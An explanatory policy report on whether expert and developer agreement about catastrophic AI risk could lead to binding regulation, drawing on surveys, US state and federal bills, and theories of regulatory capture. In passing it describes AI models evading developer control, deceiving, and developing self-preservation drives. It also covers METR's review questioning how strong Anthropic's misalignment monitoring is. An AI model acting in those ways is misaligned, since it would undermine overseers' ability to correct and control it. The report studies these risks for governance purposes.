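# Could agreement among AI developers about catastrophic risk lead to binding safety regulation? Evidence from nuclear power, aviation and medicines

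## What counts as agreement on catastrophic AI risk, and what counts as binding regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Many researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, say that such models could cause a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the specialists on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if governments and companies carry on as they are. Neil Thompson, a co-author, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that risks of that size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

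AI law does not treat them that way. Most AI governance frameworks are voluntary or state only broad principles, as the trade publication TechTarget points out, and US state laws on frontier AI mainly require companies to publish information. The comparison with reactors and aircraft needs some caution because Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies. Even so, the law is much weaker than the stated danger would suggest. Whether agreement could lead to stronger law depends on what people agree about, who they are, and what a rule must do to count as binding regulation.

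### Frontier AI and its dangers

A developer is a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, while Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies train models at or near the frontier. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well on a broad range of tasks.

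The frontier keeps moving, so lawmakers use computing power as a proxy for it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. A fixed number soon becomes outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must reassess these definitions every year.

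In Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, the head of Anthropic proposes compulsory testing for four dangers:

- Cyberattack: a model finds and exploits flaws in the software on which banks or power grids rely.
- Biological weapons: a model supplies know-how that few people now have.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
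- Automated AI research: AI systems do the work of AI researchers, which could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.

Other lists partly overlap with this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, adds the harmful manipulation of people and treats self-improving AI as part of loss of control. SB 53 leaves out automated research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. People can agree that one of these risks is worrying long before they could agree that a particular model has crossed a risk threshold.

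### Agreement on existence, size and remedy

People can agree that a catastrophic risk exists, agree on how large it is, or agree on what to do about it, and they can easily agree on one of these but not the others. Two biologists may both accept that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but one may put the chance over ten years at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Two others may agree on the probability but want different rules, because one trusts companies to manage the danger or cares more about the benefits a strict rule would delay.

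Evidence can do more to narrow disagreement about how large a risk is than about how to address it. Saeri and colleagues judged that their experts' disagreements over who should bear responsibility were largely normative, involving questions that more data would not settle, such as where liability should sit in a chain of suppliers. The researchers also did not ask which safety measures governments should adopt, so their figures show the panel's views on whether the risk exists and how large it is, but don't show which law, if any, the panel would support.

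US lawmakers have agreed that catastrophic AI risk exists without agreeing on what to do about it. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to the other two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same words. But California and New York chose disclosure, while Illinois went further and required a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

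### Whose agreement

"The AI industry agrees" can refer to several groups. The head of a company can state a belief without committing the company to anything. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, a published policy specifying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls it voluntary and says it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The two positions are compatible, since a law that covered every developer would remove much of that difficulty. Still, a chief executive's call for regulation is weak evidence of what the company will do before the regulation exists.

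Companies also differ from one another and from the sector's trade groups. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass SB 53. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Employees are another separate group. They may know of dangers that their employer has not disclosed, and SB 53 gives some of them a protected way to report to the authorities. Outside researchers are the easiest group to survey, and most of the evidence comes from them. Of the experts in the 2026 study who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people (4%) worked at frontier AI companies. The study can therefore support claims about specialists in AI risk, but almost none about developers.

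### When a harm counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues told their experts to count a harm as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The experts' threshold for deaths was about 20,000 times higher than SB 53's threshold for deaths or serious injuries, and their financial threshold was 100 times higher.

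Even these ratios compare different measures of harm. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, and counts only property damage rather than all financial losses. The experts considered all the harm a type of risk might do over five years, and their scale also included non-monetary harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. On that scale, an incident with 60 deaths would rank as "substantial", the third of five levels, and a $2 billion loss as "severe", the fourth.

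The statute also covers fewer causes of harm than the study. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Mass unemployment would not qualify, however large the loss, although the experts rated inequality and unemployment among their gravest risks. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directed the model would not qualify either. The FRONTIER Act would cover more of these attacks, since its sponsors added cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

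An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started with a threshold of 100 or more people, which the state later amended to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic later used the same threshold in a draft bill it circulated in October.

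Developers set different thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's legal compliance document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its policy and uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A company's policy on catastrophic risk can therefore cover very different events from the law it complies with.

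Probability estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The forecasters were different people from the experts, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap, but some of the apparent disagreement about the size of the risk is disagreement about what to measure. A low threshold can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Someone who accepts that AI could contribute to 51 deaths has agreed to much less than someone who thinks it could end civilisation, but a law with a low threshold can win votes from both.

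### From promises to licences

Binding regulation is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty, an order or the refusal of permission. Rules for a dangerous technology can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a public promise that it made itself | No authority; critics and customers can only complain |
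| Duty to disclose | Publish its safety practices and report incidents | In California, the attorney general, through civil penalties |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Courts, when an authority or an injured person brings a case |
| Mandatory audit | Let an independent body check its practices | In Illinois, the attorney general, through civil penalties |
| Pre-market approval | Hold back each product until an authority accepts the safety evidence | The approving authority, by refusing permission |
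| Licence to operate | Obtain permission to carry on the activity at all | The licensing authority, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |

Everything below the first row is binding, but a duty to disclose only requires a developer to tell the public something, and leaves it largely free to decide how much risk to run. SB 53 goes slightly further, because a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) confirms that the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. However, the developer writes the framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

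A duty of care is the weakest form of regulation in which the law itself limits the risk. New York nearly adopted one in the first version of its RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That version left regulators or courts to decide what "unreasonable" meant, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act lowered the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe but weakened the remedy, focusing on transparency and reporting instead. California's SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, as a hope that creates no legal duty.

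An audit's strength depends on what the auditor must check. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its obligations, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a poor safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with audits from January 2028. For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would add a harder check of whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the evaluator would have to weigh the two without a numerical limit.

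Pre-market approval keeps a product off the market until the authority says yes, whereas a power to block lets a release go ahead unless the authority acts in time. Amodei compares his proposal to aircraft regulation, but he asks for compulsory outside testing and a government power to stop or reverse a release, which is weaker than approval if the government is slow. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act is weaker still. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it.

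A licence to operate covers an organisation or a plant rather than each product, and the holder can lose it. The FRONTIER Act includes a licensing system for third-party evaluators, but developers would only need to register.

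## How far do AI developers and experts agree about catastrophic risk?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Surveys of larger groups produce less extreme figures, but they cover different harms over different periods. The largest recent attempt to estimate several AI risks at once is the study of 272 specialists by Saeri and colleagues.

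### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers share the group's answers and reasons anonymously, and the panellists can revise their own answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous colleagues, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements caused only by a misread definition.

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all of them. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI.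 Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

These are the average chances of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
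| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, only five of the 18 risks that had been above 10% stayed above that level: three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

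The panel evidently thought modest efforts would help, especially against racing. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The larger risks also had more room to fall. The drop from 16.6% to 7% is therefore poor evidence that the panel had any particular policy in mind.

Adding the probabilities of the 18 risks together would also be wrong, because the risks overlap and one catastrophe could make another more likely. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The panel never estimated the chance that at least one of the 18 would happen. Saeri and colleagues use the 10% line only as a reference point, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

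### How much the panel agreed

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the panel's average is, and individual answers varied far more. Saeri and colleagues say only that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe, but the intervals allow a rough estimate of the spread. About 120 panellists claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, the interval for that risk implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Because nobody can answer below zero, many panellists probably gave figures well under the average while a minority gave much higher ones.

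The Delphi study's formal test of consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match the median exactly. The researchers applied this test to questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not to the chance of catastrophe, because they considered such thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions. The study's 21.5% risk estimate therefore does not show that the experts agreed on that figure.

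The panel may also have leaned towards concern. Some members nominated themselves, and people who choose to specialise in a danger may rate it more highly than others would. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) do. They describe the panel's figures as consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard is loose enough to count 2% and 20% as consistent.

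### What AI researchers say

Most AI researchers don't specialise in risk. The most cited survey of their views dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts approached about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

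AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the finding as robust because four versions of the question produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for most and 10% for one. The similarity could also be a reason for doubt. One version limited the period to 100 years, yet its mean of 14.4% was almost as high as the mean with no limit. Researchers may think that any such disaster would come within a century, or many of them may have answered from a general sense of danger and paid little attention to the time limit.

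Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that organisers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of the same question before an event at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The new wording and advances in AI since 2023 may have affected the result, but the paper also points to self-selection, because people who attend an evening on AI and extinction are unlikely to be typical.

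Some researchers object to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who already expect disaster.

A newer and larger survey avoided this problem by asking an open question. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of 3,718 answers named existential risk. Another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI, meaning whether it does what people want. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.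 University and industry researchers named existential risk at similar rates.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, and some who wrote "malicious use" may have had mass-casualty weapons in mind. Many researchers accept that catastrophe is possible when asked about it, but few raise it themselves, so a legislator who asks them general questions about AI risk will mostly hear about other problems.

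The probability figures are also getting old. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, said in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. Yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that asked 241 AI models the same question, still used the 2023 answers as its measure of human opinion.

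### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety research.

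Respondents tended towards one of two outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that could develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This disagreement explains much of why the two groups can look at the same systems and reach very different probabilities of catastrophe. The split is only a tendency, though, because Field counted beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak.

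Field found that 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and also think that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how large these experts think the risk is.

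Another 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Later developments in AI can settle this disagreement, so a survey from early 2025 is a poor guide to how many people would still agree.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would help people to discuss the risk. That may be right, but concern could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature.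 The sample was also small and included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

### What developers say

The closest thing to a joint declaration by developers is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and more than 100 professors of AI.

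Elon Musk, who heads xAI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were missing from the list of prominent signatories. Musk's absence is weak evidence of his views. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". LeCun's absence reflected disagreement, since he puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

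David Krueger, the AI researcher who proposed the statement, wanted one short sentence that people with different views could all sign, so it gives no probability, date or policy. Critics suspected that company heads had signed for publicity or to shape future regulation in their own favour. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objected to warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building the technology. The company heads' motives are hard to establish, but signing did not commit their companies to anything.

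The heads of AI companies have described the size of the risk differently. Amodei has given the most specific figure, a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster, and in September 2025 he put it at 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Musk's estimate as 10–30%. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in October 2025 he said only that the risk was above zero and big enough to take seriously. Hassabis was similarly vague in 2024.

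People within a single company also disagree. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0–10% in July 2025. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of reckless development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, responded by putting the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within the next decade at over 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Some people who have left the industry give higher estimates, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who has said 70–80%.

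### Which estimates can be compared

Many of these figures answer different questions:

| Who | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Participants in a forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
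| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |

Saeri and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 3% from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and skilled forecasters exchanged arguments and estimates. That figure is compatible with their own, much higher 21.5%, because the 3% is for human extinction and the 21.5% is for an event that kills a million people.

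Other comparisons do reveal a disagreement. Hubinger and the tournament participants estimated the risk of the same harm, but Hubinger gave a higher probability over a much shorter period. These estimates conflict unless Hubinger was describing a future without adequate precautions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, does attach the condition "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's figure.

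Even one person's estimates can differ widely depending on the harm. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of human extinction. Journalists could accurately report either figure as his estimate of doom.

The estimates are also less independent than a long list of names suggests. Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. If many experts do the same, their estimates will move closer together even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

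### Low risk now, high risk later

Developers' formal reports on their current models are much less alarming than their leaders' forecasts. Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based that judgement mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic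 left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The risk can be low today and high within ten years, and Hubinger asserted both in September. If the figure is low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, that reason weakens with each new generation. But if a law lets a regulator act only when a particular model is dangerous, the regulator would have little basis for acting when the developer rates the risk as low in its own report, even if the company's chief executive expects a one-in-four chance of disaster later. METR's review covers only misalignment, so it doesn't show how dangerous the same models would be if criminals or hostile states used them.

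### Where agreement exists

Agreement that a catastrophic risk exists is broad but not unanimous. The specialists in the Delphi study, most of the researchers in Field's sample, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI hold this view, but LeCun disagrees. The evidence about developers' views comes mostly from a few executives and outspoken employees, and none of the surveys cited here has a useful sample of people who work at frontier companies.

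Experts and developers do not agree to a comparable extent on how large the risk is. Specialists' answers vary widely even when they are asked the same question about the same five-year period, and senior people at Anthropic also differ widely.

The experts agree more about who should act than about what they should do. For most of the 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues' panel reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility, and it gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But Field found little agreement, within or between professional groups, about when anyone should build AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a "broad consensus" about the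 danger to support an international halt. The surveys support the claim of consensus about the danger, but they don't show that most experts want a halt or that developers would accept one.

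## How could agreement about a risk become law?

Experts and developers can agree that a danger exists without any legislature acting on it, but political scientists and economists have described several ways such agreement can lead to a law. Governments that do not understand a problem may turn to experts, or campaigners may have a proposal ready when a disaster makes politicians want one. Companies may also ask for regulation, either to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones or to put their competitors at a disadvantage. Each route works only under certain conditions, and several can contribute to the same law.

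### Experts advise uncertain governments

Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem.

The process starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they can't work out and ask specialists to explain its causes and the likely effects of each option. The answers shape which policies the officials consider and even what they take their country's interests to be. If the specialists gain influence inside ministries or international bodies, their views can outlast the original alarm.

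Uncertainty is often not enough to make officials seek expert help, because they may not realise how little they understand. Haas notes that it often takes a crisis or shock, which can be a scientific finding that reaches the news. Officials may also consult experts to justify a policy they already want, to share the blame if it fails, or to find reasons to wait.

The evidence that experts change policy is mixed. Haas reviews earlier studies of American science policy, which found that scientists had slight and short-lived effects at best. John Ikenberry's study of post-war economic planning, in the same journal issue, found that experts could agree only on matters outside the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases. Such cases can show how experts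 succeeded, but not how often governments ignored them.

AI risk specialists only partly fit the definition. Field found a split between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent, which is a disagreement about causes. Specialists also don't agree on a policy, so a government that asks them for advice may get a clear warning followed by conflicting recommendations.

### A problem, a ready policy and a political opening

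In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams": problems that compete for attention, policy ideas already worked out, and politics, which includes the parties in power, interest groups and the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, explain that an issue reaches the government's agenda when someone joins the three streams during a brief "policy window". Kingdon called these people "policy entrepreneurs". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out that they may be lobbyists and campaigners, or less visible analysts and academics.

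A policy usually has to exist before the window for adopting it opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. Expert agreement is therefore more useful if it has already produced a bill that enough people can accept.

A disaster can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals the possibility of future harm to it. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract.

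DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, cite the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an event that ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But they also cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, which arise more often as experience of a problem accumulates. School shootings in the United States attract great attention but seldom change the law, partly because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes how interest groups try to expand or contain an issue after an event. A developer that had warned of a danger might still try to contain the issue if its own model caused an accident.

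How quickly the harm appears also matters. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it unfolded gradually and experts had expected a pandemic. It took up much of Congress's attention, but when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, policymakers had not yet drawn robust lessons from it for similar hazards. Thousands of small AI-assisted frauds might have a similar effect, whereas an AI attack that suddenly shut down a city's power supply would fit Birkland's definition well.

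Researchers who use Kingdon's theory often define its main concepts differently, and critics say that many applications lack rigour. With hindsight, researchers can easily find a problem, a policy and a political opening behind almost any law. The theory is more informative if records show that the policy existed before the event and that the event changed legislators' behaviour.

### A common rule for competing companies

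A company may believe that a danger is real and still take fewer precautions than it would like, because of its competitors. Anthropic's reason for not acting alone is that less careful developers would then set the pace. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that AI developers have this incentive to cut corners even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Self-interest, as well as concern for the public, could therefore lead a company to want a law that binds all developers.

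The law must cover every serious competitor, and an authority must enforce it. If foreign companies could escape it, or domestic ones could ignore it, a careful company would still be at a disadvantage. Companies also have a reason to ask for laws requiring precautions they already take, since complying would cost them nothing extra. Such a law could force careless companies to improve without changing what the leading ones do.

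Friedman doubts that conventional regulation can keep up with AI and proposes shared liability instead. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky its own business was. This would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. One objection is that a developer might take more risks if others shared the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay all it can first, although he accepts that bankrupting a developer could sometimes do more harm than good.

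### Rules that burden competitors

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for the industry's benefit. He rejected the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry often gains more when the state keeps out new competitors, holds back substitute products or fixes prices than when it gives the industry cash, because cash attracts new companies that claim a share.

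Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that 48 US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so they threatened railways less in states where rail journeys were longer. Those states tended to allow heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

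The two states' rules are hard to explain as road safety measures. The comparison between states is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the limits matched the railways' interests, not that the railways secured those limits. States with better roads also tended to allow heavier four-wheeled trucks, as a government worried about road damage would do.

ProMarket, in a retrospective on the article, criticises Stigler for overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. A common rule meant to protect careful companies can therefore burden small competitors even if nobody intended it to. Legislators can reduce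 this effect by giving small companies lighter duties, as California did in SB 53.

Companies rarely win such rules by asking openly for protection. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how they can benefit from other people's sincere campaigns. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition. As a government economist reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

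The alliance needs a widely shared public concern and an organised group that would gain from the proposed remedy. The two sides do not have to cooperate or even like each other. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it does leave open whether the danger is real. A company's profit from a rule is little evidence either way, since the Baptists could have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers profited from limits on its sale.

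### When to believe an industry's warning

A company that warns about its own product may be sincere, but it may also be advertising the product's power or building support for a rule that would hurt smaller competitors. The warning is easier to believe if the company also makes a sacrifice that it would refuse to make if it didn't believe the warning. Signing the Statement on AI Risk required very little sacrifice from the heads of AI companies. Delaying a profitable release would be a much larger sacrifice, as would supporting a law that let a regulator block the company's own models.

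How much a developer sacrifices by supporting a regulation depends on what it would pay compared with its competitors. A large developer that supports a compulsory $10 million audit makes no real sacrifice if the audit would drive several smaller companies out of the market.

A warning is also more believable if outsiders can check the evidence, because they do not have to guess the speaker's motives. METR's access to unpublished material helped it test Anthropic's reassuring claim about its models, and similar access would let outsiders test an alarming claim. However, it is easier to check what a model does today than to check a forecast about models that nobody has built.

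Experts should also be willing to change their minds. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities of experts from interest groups partly because the experts would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. This willingness separated whale biologists from both the whaling industry and environmental campaigners in the dispute over whaling. Legislators could test AI experts and developers in the same way by asking what evidence would make them withdraw a warning.

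### Where a risk estimate enters the law

In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. It doesn't need an exact probability to find that a harm was foreseeable. A developer whose chief executive had publicly warned about AI-designed pathogens would struggle to argue that nobody could have anticipated one. Probability matters more when the court decides which precautions were reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

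Liability has less influence on the largest risks because a company cannot pay more than it has. Once a potential loss is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no AI developer could cover a catastrophe of that size.

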